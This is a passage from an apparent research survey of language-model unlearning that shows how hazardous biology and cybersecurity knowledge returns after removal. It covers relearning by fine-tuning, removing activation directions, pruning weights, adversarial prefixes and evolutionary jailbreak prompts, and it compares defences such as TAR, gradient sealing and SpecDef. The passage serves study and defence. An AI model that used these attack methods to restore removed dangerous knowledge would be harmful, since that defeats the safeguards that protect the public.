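| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Unlearning that changed all the weights was no safer. After gradient ascent on all the weights, relearning raised the average from 1.27 to 6.2. Replies that had been gibberish became relevant again and included details that were not in the public articles.

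These grades measure how good an answer looks to GPT-4. A fluent but wrong answer could earn a high grade, so the grades do not translate into accuracy on hazardous questions. The experiment also separates recovery from teaching less strictly than Deeb and Roger's design, since general biology can help with a question that it does not answer outright. Hu and colleagues ran a stricter test with copyrighted text, because the exact wording of a novel cannot be deduced from a description of its characters. They made a Llama-2 model memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned it, and then fine-tuned the model on generic facts about three of the characters. The model again produced passages from the excerpt word for word, most readily when it had been unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

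The attack easily restored the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, especially when the attacker knew which layer RMU had corrupted, but it did not get the model to complete sentences on the subject. Accuracy on WMDP can therefore return before the ability to write useful text does.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Benign fine-tuning has the widest consequences because it needs no attacker. In the best-known result, from Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised RMU's biology accuracy to 61.6% and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. A thousand examples restored all three protected models completely. Łucki and colleagues describe the ten examples as unrelated, and they do contain none of the tested knowledge. But the retain data they describe covers subjects such as general biology, so the examples may be closer to virology than a customer's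 invoices or recipes would be.

Deeb and Roger tested recovery across less closely related subjects. They sorted the subjects in MMLU into ten groups with little knowledge in common and unlearned five of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four of the unlearned groups, as an attacker might, and knowledge in the fifth came back. Developers often remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, as Dang and colleagues did in 2026, and this result suggests that training on one could help restore the other. This is an inference from school and university subjects, though, and recovery between two hazardous fields might be harder. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that removed knowledge could be recovered from their own models.

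Researchers disagree about how closely fine-tuning text must relate to the forgotten knowledge to recover it. In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues taught a Llama-2 model lists of English first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then unlearned the male names. Fine-tuning on English text that ended in "Anthony" brought the pair back in every test, while lists of women's names did so in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%. Results on larger tasks in BLUR, a benchmark Hu built with other colleagues in 2025, were similar, with stronger recovery when the text was closer in subject to the forgotten knowledge.

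Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated the BLUR experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and found two flaws. The sets of related text were larger than the sets of unrelated text, so a single pass through them gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. They gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the highest recovery at any point. On Zephyr-7B and WMDP, with NPO, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On a Harry Potter task, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

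They propose that similarity of wording matters more than subject. To measure it they count the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence)

Two 40-character questions that differ by ten edits score 0.75.

Their main test used TOFU and a Llama-2 chat model. The knowledge to remove was the full names of ten invented authors, and every question about them asked for the full name of the author born in a certain place on a certain date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions in the same form as the forgotten ones, but about different authors. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

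After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though many of the questions and answers contained the authors' names. Training on questions in the same form as the forgotten ones brought the names back within a few updates. The pattern also held for NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB removed the names fastest, but they then came back completely. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to unlearning suppressing the repeated phrasing of an answer more than the name inside it. They found that paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning reduced the effect.

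This is strong evidence about TOFU, where hundreds of questions come from the same few templates, but weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge, since the forget sets for WMDP consist of scientific papers and code. BLUR's three grades of relatedness on WMDP had similarity scores of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18, so wording can explain little of the difference in recovery between them. The result on Hu's lists of names is also inconclusive, because a list of women's names shares both subject and form with a list of men's.

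Either account should worry a company that offers fine-tuning. It can reject training files about dangerous pathogens, but if similar phrasing is enough to restore the knowledge, harmless files can do it too, and rejecting those would turn away ordinary customers. Yoon and colleagues also found that training low-rank adapters recovered the forgotten names faster than training all the weights.

### Removing a direction from the activations

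Some attacks recover knowledge without changing the model's weights, so they cannot have taught it to the model. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and the unlearned model on hazardous prompts and averaged the difference at each layer. They then removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. An earlier attempt by other researchers, which removed a single direction across all layers, had reached 54.2%.

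The 64.7% result is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than the 61.6% from fine-tuning on ten examples, with which it is sometimes confused. The attack behind it uses one averaged direction for each layer, which cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so RMU must have left nearly all the tested knowledge in place and added something that blocked it. The attack normally requires the original model for comparison, but the team also developed a version that doesn't, and fine-tuning can produce a substitute for the original.

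The same attack was less effective on NPO, which reached only 45.1%, and did more collateral damage, lowering its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. Łucki and colleagues take NPO's better results across their tests as a sign of deeper unlearning, though with a greater loss of general ability.

Deleting weights gives similar evidence, because deletion cannot add knowledge. The team identified the weights each protection depended on, which were 0.9% of the total for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Removing these weights raised accuracy by at least ten points in all three models, and the RMU model's accuracy returned to 54.0%.

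### Reading intermediate layers

The logit lens translates the activations at any layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Łucki and colleagues used it to see which of the four answer options each layer favoured. In the original Zephyr-7B, the right answers became readable from layer 19 onward, and the best layer scored 66.2%. The best layer scored 31.8% in the RMU model, 38.6% in the NPO model and 48.2% in the DPO model, so DPO, an ordinary safety training method, hid the answers least well.

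The RMU model returned to its full score when the team removed directions from its activations, which confirms that the noise had only hidden the knowledge from probes and similar readings. On its own, RMU's 31.8% would look like success, as the failed probes of Li and colleagues did.

### Prompting

Users of a hosted model can often interact with it only through prompts. Li and colleagues' automated search for a string that would break RMU had failed. Łucki and colleagues suspected that the noise RMU adds to the activations had caused the failure, so they adapted the search. Their version looks for text that, placed before a question, keeps the model from detecting a hazardous topic, so the noise never starts. They tuned the search on six questions, and the resulting text raised accuracy across the biology benchmark to 53.9% for RMU and 46.0% for NPO.

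Finding such a prefix requires the model's weights, but anyone who obtains one for an open-weight model could paste it into a service that runs the same model. The practical value of these prefixes is less clear. With some, the RMU model picked the right multiple-choice options but still wrote gibberish. With others, it held a conversation but often gave confident wrong answers.

More recent attacks use only prompts. *REBEL* (2026) uses a second language model to write the prompts and judge the replies, and improves the prompts through evolutionary search. On the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, it recovered the forgotten information in 60% of cases from a model unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. For a model unlearned with gradient difference, it raised the rate only from 1.75% to 8.25%. In a test on 100 WMDP questions, it also extracted hazardous biology answers from unlearned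 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had scored close to chance on direct questions.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tests several kinds of prompting against a model unlearned using NPO with a retain term. The worst-case recovery score was 39.6 for paraphrased questions, 45.2 for conversations over several turns, and 53.6 for jailbreaks. The paper promotes a rival method, so the NPO model may not have been tuned carefully, but even the rival scored 38.4 under jailbreaks. Fine-tuning restored 90% of the NPO model's original performance in only 290 steps on at most 50 examples.

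Hu and colleagues note that a prompt filter might make their relearning attack useless, because a relearned model must still receive a hazardous question to answer it. An attacker would then also need a jailbreak to get past the filter. Hu and colleagues did not test this combination.

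## Why fine-tuning restores the knowledge so quickly

The results of Łucki and colleagues and of Deeb and Roger suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it, so fine-tuning only has to undo the suppression. But the methods they attacked only roughly imitate an oracle, and a method that reproduced an oracle's behaviour exactly might also remove the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested this by training a model to match a real oracle.

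### Copying an oracle's outputs

They ran the experiment on language and on arithmetic, with small models that they pretrained themselves.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens of English and all four operations |
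| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens of English, addition and subtraction |
| Relearning attack | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

The arithmetic data consisted of equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and short word problems about marbles or cookies.

Lee and colleagues then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The oracle was the teacher. For each token, the training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

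KL = sum over possible next tokens of p_oracle × log(p_oracle / p_student)

If the oracle gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities agree. The training text included Korean in the language experiment, and multiplication and division in the arithmetic experiment, so the student learned to respond to this material as poorly as the oracle did.

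One student began as the original model, which had both abilities, and another began with random weights. By the end of distillation, the divergence was close to zero for both. The team then fine-tuned the two students and the oracle on the forget data, at ten learning rates from one millionth to one thousandth.

The student that started as the original model quickly regained the lost ability, either Korean or multiplication and division, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. This gap appeared at every learning rate tested. The Korean attack used less than 1% as much Korean text as the original model's pretraining.

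Before the attack, all three models gave nearly the same outputs on the forget data, so testing their answers could not have distinguished the student that later recovered the old ability from the other two models. Both students had read the same Korean text during distillation and been trained to copy the same predictions. They differed in their starting weights, so some form of the old ability must have remained in the original model's weights.

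The training objective helps explain why fine-tuning restores the knowledge so quickly. Once a student's outputs match the oracle's, the loss is near zero, so further training barely changes the weights. Gradient ascent, NPO and MaxEnt also compute their losses from the model's outputs, and their targets are cruder than a real oracle. This shows that matching an oracle's outputs is not enough to remove the knowledge, but not that every output-based method must fail, since many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs.

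The experiment is an imperfect model of the hazardous-knowledge problem. Korean made up half of the original model's pretraining data, while virology makes up a tiny fraction of a commercial model's, and a language is a broad skill, not a collection of facts. Deeb and Roger partly address this gap, because they found similar recovery of individual facts in a model with eight billion weights. Distilling the student that began with random weights also took a full pass through the pretraining data. Unlearning is meant to avoid that much computation, and Lee and colleagues later tried to reduce it with a method called UNDO.

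### A thin wrapper over old abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) suggests one way an ability could survive unlearning, though it predates RMU and NPO and concerns fine-tuning in general. The experiments used artificial tasks simple enough to study the network's internals by pruning parts of it and training probes on its activations. Fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities built in pretraining. It usually added a minimal transformation on top of them, a "wrapper", that made them appear to have changed. When the network was then fine-tuned on a task that needed a wrapped ability, it began using that ability again after a few gradient steps. Language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, behaved similarly.

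If unlearning also adds a wrapper, an attacker should be able to remove it by changing very little of the model. Consistent with this, Łucki and colleagues restored much of the RMU model's biology score by pruning 0.9% of its weights.

More recent work suggests that the wrapper gets harder to remove as fine-tuning continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it to stop using some of the rules, and then retrained it on the original grammar. Relearning time was the number of retraining steps until the network used the deleted rules at a rate of 0.45, compared with 0.5 under the original grammar. Fine-tuning suppressed the rules quickly at first and then changed the network more slowly. Networks taken from between these two phases relearned the rules at levels 2 to 4 of the grammar faster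 than a randomly initialised network learned them, and the advantage was larger at higher levels.

Relearning took longer at every level when fine-tuning had lasted longer, which resembles Hu and colleagues' finding that their attacks were less successful after longer unlearning. Relearning was fast except for the rules at the lowest level. A new network learned these within very few steps, while a fine-tuned network needed longer because it first had to undo the suppression. So although fast relearning is a sign that knowledge survived, slow relearning does not always mean it is gone.

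*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning, in five languages, to find the layers where unlearning takes effect. The activations stayed almost identical through the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply in the last third. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns its internal representation into words and leaves the encoding of the sensitive knowledge largely intact. The evidence supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second, because the later layers could have lost facts they once supplied even though activations in the earlier layers barely changed. The pattern also cannot hold for every unlearning method, since RMU deliberately corrupts activations at a fairly early layer.

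### One inhibitor for the whole forget set

A wrapper explains why recovery takes few steps, but not why fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts brings back the others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that unlearning creates an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses certain responses in certain contexts, and that one inhibitor covers the whole forget set. Fine-tuning on any part of the set would then disable the inhibitor for all of it.

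Layered unlearning was designed to test this idea by building several inhibitors instead of one. Suppose the forget set has two parts, A and B. Ordinary unlearning removes both together. Layered unlearning first removes A while training the model to keep B, which requires an inhibitor that acts on A alone. It then removes A and B together. If the hypothesis is right, an attacker who fine-tunes on B will disable whatever suppresses B, but not the inhibitor for A.

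Their simplest test used a classifier that recognised clusters of points on a plane by combining 144 bell-shaped functions arranged in a grid, each with an adjustable weight. Ordinary unlearning cut its accuracy on cluster group A from 100% to 2%, and relearning group B then raised it to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A only to 30%. The protection did not extend to B, because relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%.

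A one-layer transformer that predicted sequences of three possible tokens gave a more balanced result. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on both parts from 91% to about 33%, the level of chance. Relearning one part then raised accuracy on the other to 76–78% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 51–53% after layered unlearning.

Qian and colleagues also split WMDP and other question sets into parts and unlearned them from Zephyr-7B. With RMU as the underlying method, layering again produced a one-way barrier, and fine-tuning on the second of three parts brought back the third but not the first. With SimNPO the gain was smaller and more symmetric. The inhibitor hypothesis predicts these results, which are hard to explain if fine-tuning only teaches the model to answer multiple-choice questions again. But the team did not find an inhibitor inside Zephyr-7B, so the evidence for one in a large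 model is indirect. Łucki and colleagues came closest to a direct observation when they restored the full biology score by removing a direction from the RMU model's activations.

The barrier was also weaker when the attacker fine-tuned on documents instead of multiple-choice questions. Recovery increased by an average of 5% for ordinary RMU and by 10% for layered RMU. The layered figure is for the case layering protects best, where the attacker had the later parts of the forget set and the test covered the earlier ones.

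The small models suggest that recovery may spread through the parts of a network that many pieces of knowledge share. In the classifier, relearning spread further when the clusters of A and B overlapped more, and less when the groups were separated. Points that lie close together depend on the same bell-shaped functions, so the inhibitor there is probably just a set of lowered weights that both groups share. Relearning spread little or not at all in a version of the transformer that had no attention layer, only a separate set of numbers for each token.

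### Changes in directions that many texts share

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, made that idea measurable in Llama-3.1-8B. They treated each layer's activations on forget-set text as points in 4,096 dimensions, and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the points spread most, then the perpendicular direction in which they spread next most, and so on. A few of these directions, the dominant components, accounted for nearly all the spread, while the remaining minor components each accounted for very little.

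Unlearning mostly moved activations along the dominant components. To see how much of this movement an attack reversed, Xiao and colleagues calculated, for each component v,

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r)·v ÷ (h_u − h_o)·v

where h_o is the activation before unlearning, h_u the activation after it, and h_r the activation after the relearning attack. If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along v and the attack moves it back to 9.2, the ratio is 0.9. The ratios for dominant components were often above 0.9, and those for minor components were much lower. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, for full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, and for forget sets of different sizes.

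Their explanation is that dominant components represent what many texts share, such as topic or sentence structure. When an attacker fine-tunes on related text, every example pushes these components in the same direction. Minor components represent details that differ from text to text, and the pushes largely cancel out. From a simplified, linear model of training they derive

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

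Here σ² is the spread along the component, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. If c × σ² is 0.1 for a dominant component, 50 steps reverse 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the spread, 50 steps reverse about 5%.

The derivation assumes that the weights change little and that the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget set, so it does not explain recovery from unrelated text. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies that case in a setting where each concept is a "clause" that researchers can trace to individual neurons. The model regained an erased clause after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. This could have happened through random drift or because the unrelated clauses shared features with the erased one, and training restored those features to their earlier state. To tell these apart,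 the researchers measured the fraction of the weight change that ran parallel to the change made by erasure. It was close to 1 in every fine-tuning scenario, which favours shared features over random drift.

If dominant components are the weak point, unlearning that avoids them should last longer. Xiao and colleagues' defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average direction and the leading components from an activation before calculating the unlearning loss. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which, much like circuit breaking, pushes the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks to be at right angles to their original values. Some versions also used CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method by other researchers that removes dominant components from the weight updates. Another version added SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), which looks for weights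 that can be changed slightly without much effect on the model's behaviour.

The attack was Deeb and Roger's, with 80% of the questions used for fine-tuning and 20% for testing. The table shows percent accuracy on the two WMDP subjects.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after attack | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
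| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |

On its own, MCU lowered accuracy after the attack by only 0.7 to 3.8 points. If changes to dominant components fully explained the fast recovery, MCU should have lowered it far more. CIR accounted for most of the reduction, and on cybersecurity, combining CIR with SAM worked better than combining it with MCU. Xiao and colleagues argue that CIR works for a related reason, because it confines unlearning to changes that fine-tuning reverses slowly.

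A control experiment is better evidence for their account. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, they subtracted the same number of middle-ranked or random components instead of the leading ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was then about 37%, the same as without MCU, compared with 31.6% when they subtracted the leading ones. Biology showed a similar but smaller difference. There are only about 41 held-out questions for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence on their own.

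Another experiment tested an attacker who has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Gradient ascent failed completely, and cybersecurity accuracy returned to 58.6%. After unlearning with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU together, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%, and the model's MMLU score was almost the same as before unlearning.

These results do not establish that MCU removes knowledge. Changing minor components may also just hide it, in a way that takes longer to undo. The attacks used fewer than 200 questions for fine-tuning, and Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), which they acknowledge might also bring knowledge back.

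### A limit on guarantees

Experiments can only show that an unlearning method withstood the attacks tried against it. A mathematical guarantee would be stronger, but *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves that one kind of guarantee can't be useful.

Let A be the training algorithm, S the training data and D the forget set. An after-the-fact unlearning algorithm U receives the finished model A(S), the data S and the forget set D. Gunn's definition of certified unlearning requires some algorithm Ā such that, for every S and D,

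U(A(S), S, D) ≈ Ā(S without D)

The sign ≈ means the two results are indistinguishable by some chosen standard. The condition requires the unlearned model to depend only on the remaining data.

Suppose that U meets this condition for every training algorithm, so that its guarantee holds however the developer trained the model. Let A be any ordinary algorithm and let x be an item that is not in S. Let B be an algorithm that trains exactly as A does unless its data contain x, in which case it returns a model with every weight set to zero. The guarantee must hold for B too.

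U starts from a properly trained model if the developer trains on S with B and then unlearns D, but from a blank model if the developer trains on S plus x and then unlearns D and x. The remaining data are the same in both cases, so the guarantee makes the two results nearly indistinguishable. U must therefore do as well from a blank model as from a trained one, so it makes no real use of the trained model and cannot do better than retraining.

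Some published methods have security proofs that do not depend on the training algorithm. These methods do not contradict the result, because they come with no proof that the model still works well afterwards. Gunn says that where the security proofs apply, the methods can be seen as "essentially re-training in disguise".

The result does not rule out guarantees that depend on a particular training algorithm. Gunn's main contribution takes a similar approach, but it predicts what a model would have done without certain data and does not produce an unlearned model. It requires extra computation during training, so a developer can't apply it to a model that is already trained. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the overhead factor. The method also assumes that the model's behaviour responds smoothly to small changes in the training data. Gunn checked this on a very small model trained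 on a list of names, predicting how it would have handled "max" had it never seen the 18 names that contain an "x".

The proof does not cover methods without guarantees, such as RMU, NPO and MCU. Gunn says these methods may or may not work in practice, so the result gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to undo any particular one of them. The definition also suits privacy better than dangerous capabilities, because it assumes that the developer can list the items to forget. A certificate for a partial list would not establish what the model had learned from the unlisted items.

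## Unlearning methods designed to withstand fine-tuning

Gunn's proof rules out one kind of guarantee, but it leaves room for a method that resists fine-tuning in practice. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU train a model to do badly on the forget set at the time of release. Nothing in their losses concerns what happens when someone trains the model further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, a different team from the one that introduced WMDP, express this gap as a formula. Suppose an attacker takes one training step,

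θ⁺ = θ − η × g

where θ is the released weights, g is the gradient that the attacker's data produce, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If S measures the model's ability in the forbidden subject, then for a small step

S(θ⁺) − S(θ) ≈ −η × (∇S · g)

where ∇S is the direction in which S rises fastest. The right-hand side depends on gradients and not on S(θ), the score at release. Two models could both score 26% on WMDP and still regain the knowledge at very different speeds. A designer who wants durable unlearning therefore has to control the gradient as well as the score.

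The best argument for robust removal is that a developer could apply it to an existing model with far less computation than a new pretraining run. It only has to make recovering the removed knowledge take about as much work as learning the subject from scratch, because an attacker would then gain nothing by starting from the hardened model.

Li, Wang and colleagues also define an attack as successful if it raises the forbidden score above one threshold while the model's general ability stays above another. They consider a model protected against a class of attacks if no attack in that class succeeds and the protection itself reduced general ability only slightly. A claim of durability therefore applies only to a particular class of attacks, and the classes that a method's inventors test are usually narrow.

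### Training against simulated attacks

TAR (tampering attack resistance), from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates an attacker during training. In each round, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, and measures how much it has relearned. The developer then updates the original weights so that the next attacked copy does worse, while a retain term in the loss preserves other abilities. Simulating these attacks adds computation to every round. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods train against only a narrow class of tampering attacks, and suggest that training against a more varied set might give protection that generalises better.

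Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) replaces the simulated attack with a search over nearby weights. Added to an unlearning method, it minimises

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ)

together with the usual retain term. Here δ is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Training finds the nearby weights at which the model remembers most, and then adjusts the model so that it forgets even there. The result is a flat region around the unlearned weights, in which small changes do not bring the knowledge back.

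Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations. During training, an automated search looks for small changes to the model's activations that revive the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to suppress the behaviour despite them. Fine-tuning also changes activations, so a model that resists such changes may resist some fine-tuning too.

ILU uses invariance training, which is meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning on other tasks. During unlearning, it adds a penalty that grows when training on those tasks would move the weights away from their unlearned values. RepNoise trains the model to make its activations on harmful text look like noise, so that an attacker's fine-tuning has little information to build on.

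### Slowing the attacker's convergence

Some defences aim to increase the number of training steps that an attacker needs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* starts from a standard result about gradient-based training. Under the best possible method that uses only gradients, and with a well-behaved loss, getting within ε of the lowest loss takes at least about

√(2 × L × d² / ε) − 1 steps

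where d is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and L measures how sharply the loss surface curves. A defender has little control over d, since a pretrained model already lies close to the best weights for most tasks. Increasing L is more promising. If L becomes 10,000 times larger, the number of steps grows a hundredfold, because the attacker must take smaller steps to avoid overshooting.

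The paper's method, SpecDef, increases L without changing what the model does. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. SpecDef picks five layers at random, multiplies the 25 largest stretches in each by α, and inserts an extra layer beside each that reverses the change. For example, a layer that computes 2x could become two layers that multiply by 20,000 and then by 0.0001. The output is still 2x, but if a training step adds 0.001 to the second number, the output jumps to 22x, whereas the same change to the original layer would give 2.001x. Training with ordinary step sizes therefore ruins the model. SpecDef left scores on MMLU and other standard tests within about a point, and applying it to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

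SpecDef slows training on every kind of data, so it would hinder a hospital adapting the model to its own records as much as it would hinder an attacker. That removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* describes BECON, a method intended to slow only harmful training. BECON uses the condition number κ, the largest curvature of the loss surface divided by the smallest. For a simple loss, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t of its starting value. After 300 steps, this limit is 5% if κ is 100 and 97% if κ is 10,000. Because it is only an upper limit, training can still be fast when κ is high. BECON therefore also trains the model toward a plateau, a region where one small step in the attacker's preferred direction hardly reduces the harmful loss. For a step of length ρ, it penalises approximately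 ρ × ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the harmful loss.

### Sealing and pruning the routes that learning uses

Gradient sealing, a method from Li, Wang and colleagues, uses the gates in a model's feed-forward layers. Each gate applies a function to its input. When the input is far below zero, the function is almost flat, so almost no gradient passes through the gate and training can hardly change the weights that feed it.

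The method first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on hazardous text and records which gates' inputs rise, since these are the gates that learning recruits. It then returns to the original weights and adds a sealing term to an ordinary unlearning loss:

L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)² over the selected gates

The threshold τ is negative. If τ is −4 and a gate's input is −1, the term contributes 9 and pushes the input down. Once the input falls below −4, the term contributes nothing.

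An experiment from the same paper suggests a limit to this approach. The researchers took a small model that had never learned about 20 invented authors and selected the 10% of feed-forward channels in each layer that changed most in the disposable copy. They then blocked all learning through those channels while the model trained on the authors. This reduced what the model learned by only about 24%, so roughly three-quarters of the learning happened elsewhere in the network. Sealing also closed the gates only partly, reducing the average slope at the selected gates by 23–24% on questions about the invented authors and by 11% on retain inputs.

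Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, set selected weights to zero. Their method, forget–retain pruning, is based on the fact that training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the input channel that feeds it. A weight whose channel responds to hacking text but not to ordinary text will hardly move when someone fine-tunes the model on ordinary text. They score each weight by

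importance = |w| × (channel activity on forget text ÷ channel activity on retain text)

Chen and colleagues' method multiplies each weight by the ratio of its channel's activity on forget text to its activity on retain text. A weight of 0.5 scores 30 if its channel's activity is 6 on forget text and 0.1 on retain text, but only 0.5 if the activity is equal on both. The method prunes the highest-ranking weights after adjusting for their size and their importance to retained knowledge. Chen and colleagues present this as a correction to Siddiqui and colleagues, who linked robustness to how far unlearning moves the weights, because random damage also moves the weights a long way. Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, the selectivity of the weight changes predicted recovery much better than the total distance the weights moved.

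### What the inventors report

The table gives results from the developers of four of these methods, as accuracy on WMDP questions after the attack unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Model and subject | Attack | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON, added to NPO | Zephyr-7B, biology | 60 forget-set examples | 63% with NPO alone | 36% |
| Gradient sealing | Zephyr-7B, biology | 125 updates on forget-set documents | 65.4% with no unlearning, 34.8% with RMU | 34.1% |
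| Gradient sealing | Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 125 updates on forget-set documents | 43.8% with no unlearning, 32.5% with RMU | 30.2% |
| Forget–retain pruning | Qwen2.5-14B, cybersecurity | Fine-tuning on retain data | 55.2% with RMU | 41.7% |
| SpecDef (α = 10,000), added to ELM, an existing unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Fine-tuning on WMDP questions at five learning rates | Passed 60% in 20–120 steps with ELM alone | Model broke within 10 steps |

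BECON shows a large gain, but against a very small attack. Gradient sealing has the lowest scores in the table on both subjects, but on biology it is less than a point below RMU. Łucki and colleagues undid RMU on the same Zephyr-7B model with ten examples, so an attack that leaves RMU at 34.8% is too weak to show that gradient sealing adds durability.

Cybersecurity accuracy after forget–retain pruning held steady under fine-tuning, but the pruning had removed less than half of the original model's margin over chance. Accuracy before the attack was 42.9%, compared with 58.3% for the original model and 25% expected by chance. Pruning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it by less than a point. A milder pruning method kept MMLU at 76.4% but reduced cybersecurity accuracy only to 51.5%.

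The method did better on TOFU, where Chen and colleagues compared it with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. They measured extraction strength, which rises as a model needs less of an answer's beginning to complete the rest word for word. Averaged over three attacks on a Llama model with one billion weights, it was 0.085 after pruning, 0.525 after RMU and 0.072 for the retrained model. The closeness of the pruned and retrained models is probably the best evidence that a hardened method can work. However, the pruned model's utility score after the attacks was 0.444, compared with 0.591 for the retrained model.

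### Tests by other teams

Casper and colleagues reviewed second-party tests, in which people other than a defence's inventors try to break it. In these tests, ordinary safety training and unlearning repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best second-party result Casper and colleagues knew of was resistance to several hundred steps.

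Casper and colleagues cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi and colleagues, as evidence that results are sensitive to the attacker's settings and that methods which survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. They cite the same paper and a study of tampering attacks by Che and colleagues as evidence that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another. They apply the limit of several hundred fine-tuning steps even to methods designed for tamper resistance.

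Part of the gap comes from measuring attacks in different units. An attacker who trains on 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 310 steps, so "ten thousand examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports a more detailed test, a relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average number of steps, over three runs, that the model needed to pass 60% on held-out WMDP biology questions. If it never passed 60%, the table gives its accuracy when the run ended at 510 steps. Learning rates are in millionths.

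| Model | Rate 1 | Rate 5 | Rate 10 | Rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 55.8% at 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 50.6% at 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 45.6% at 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 44.4% at 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| RepNoise | 46.8% at 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 30.7% at 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

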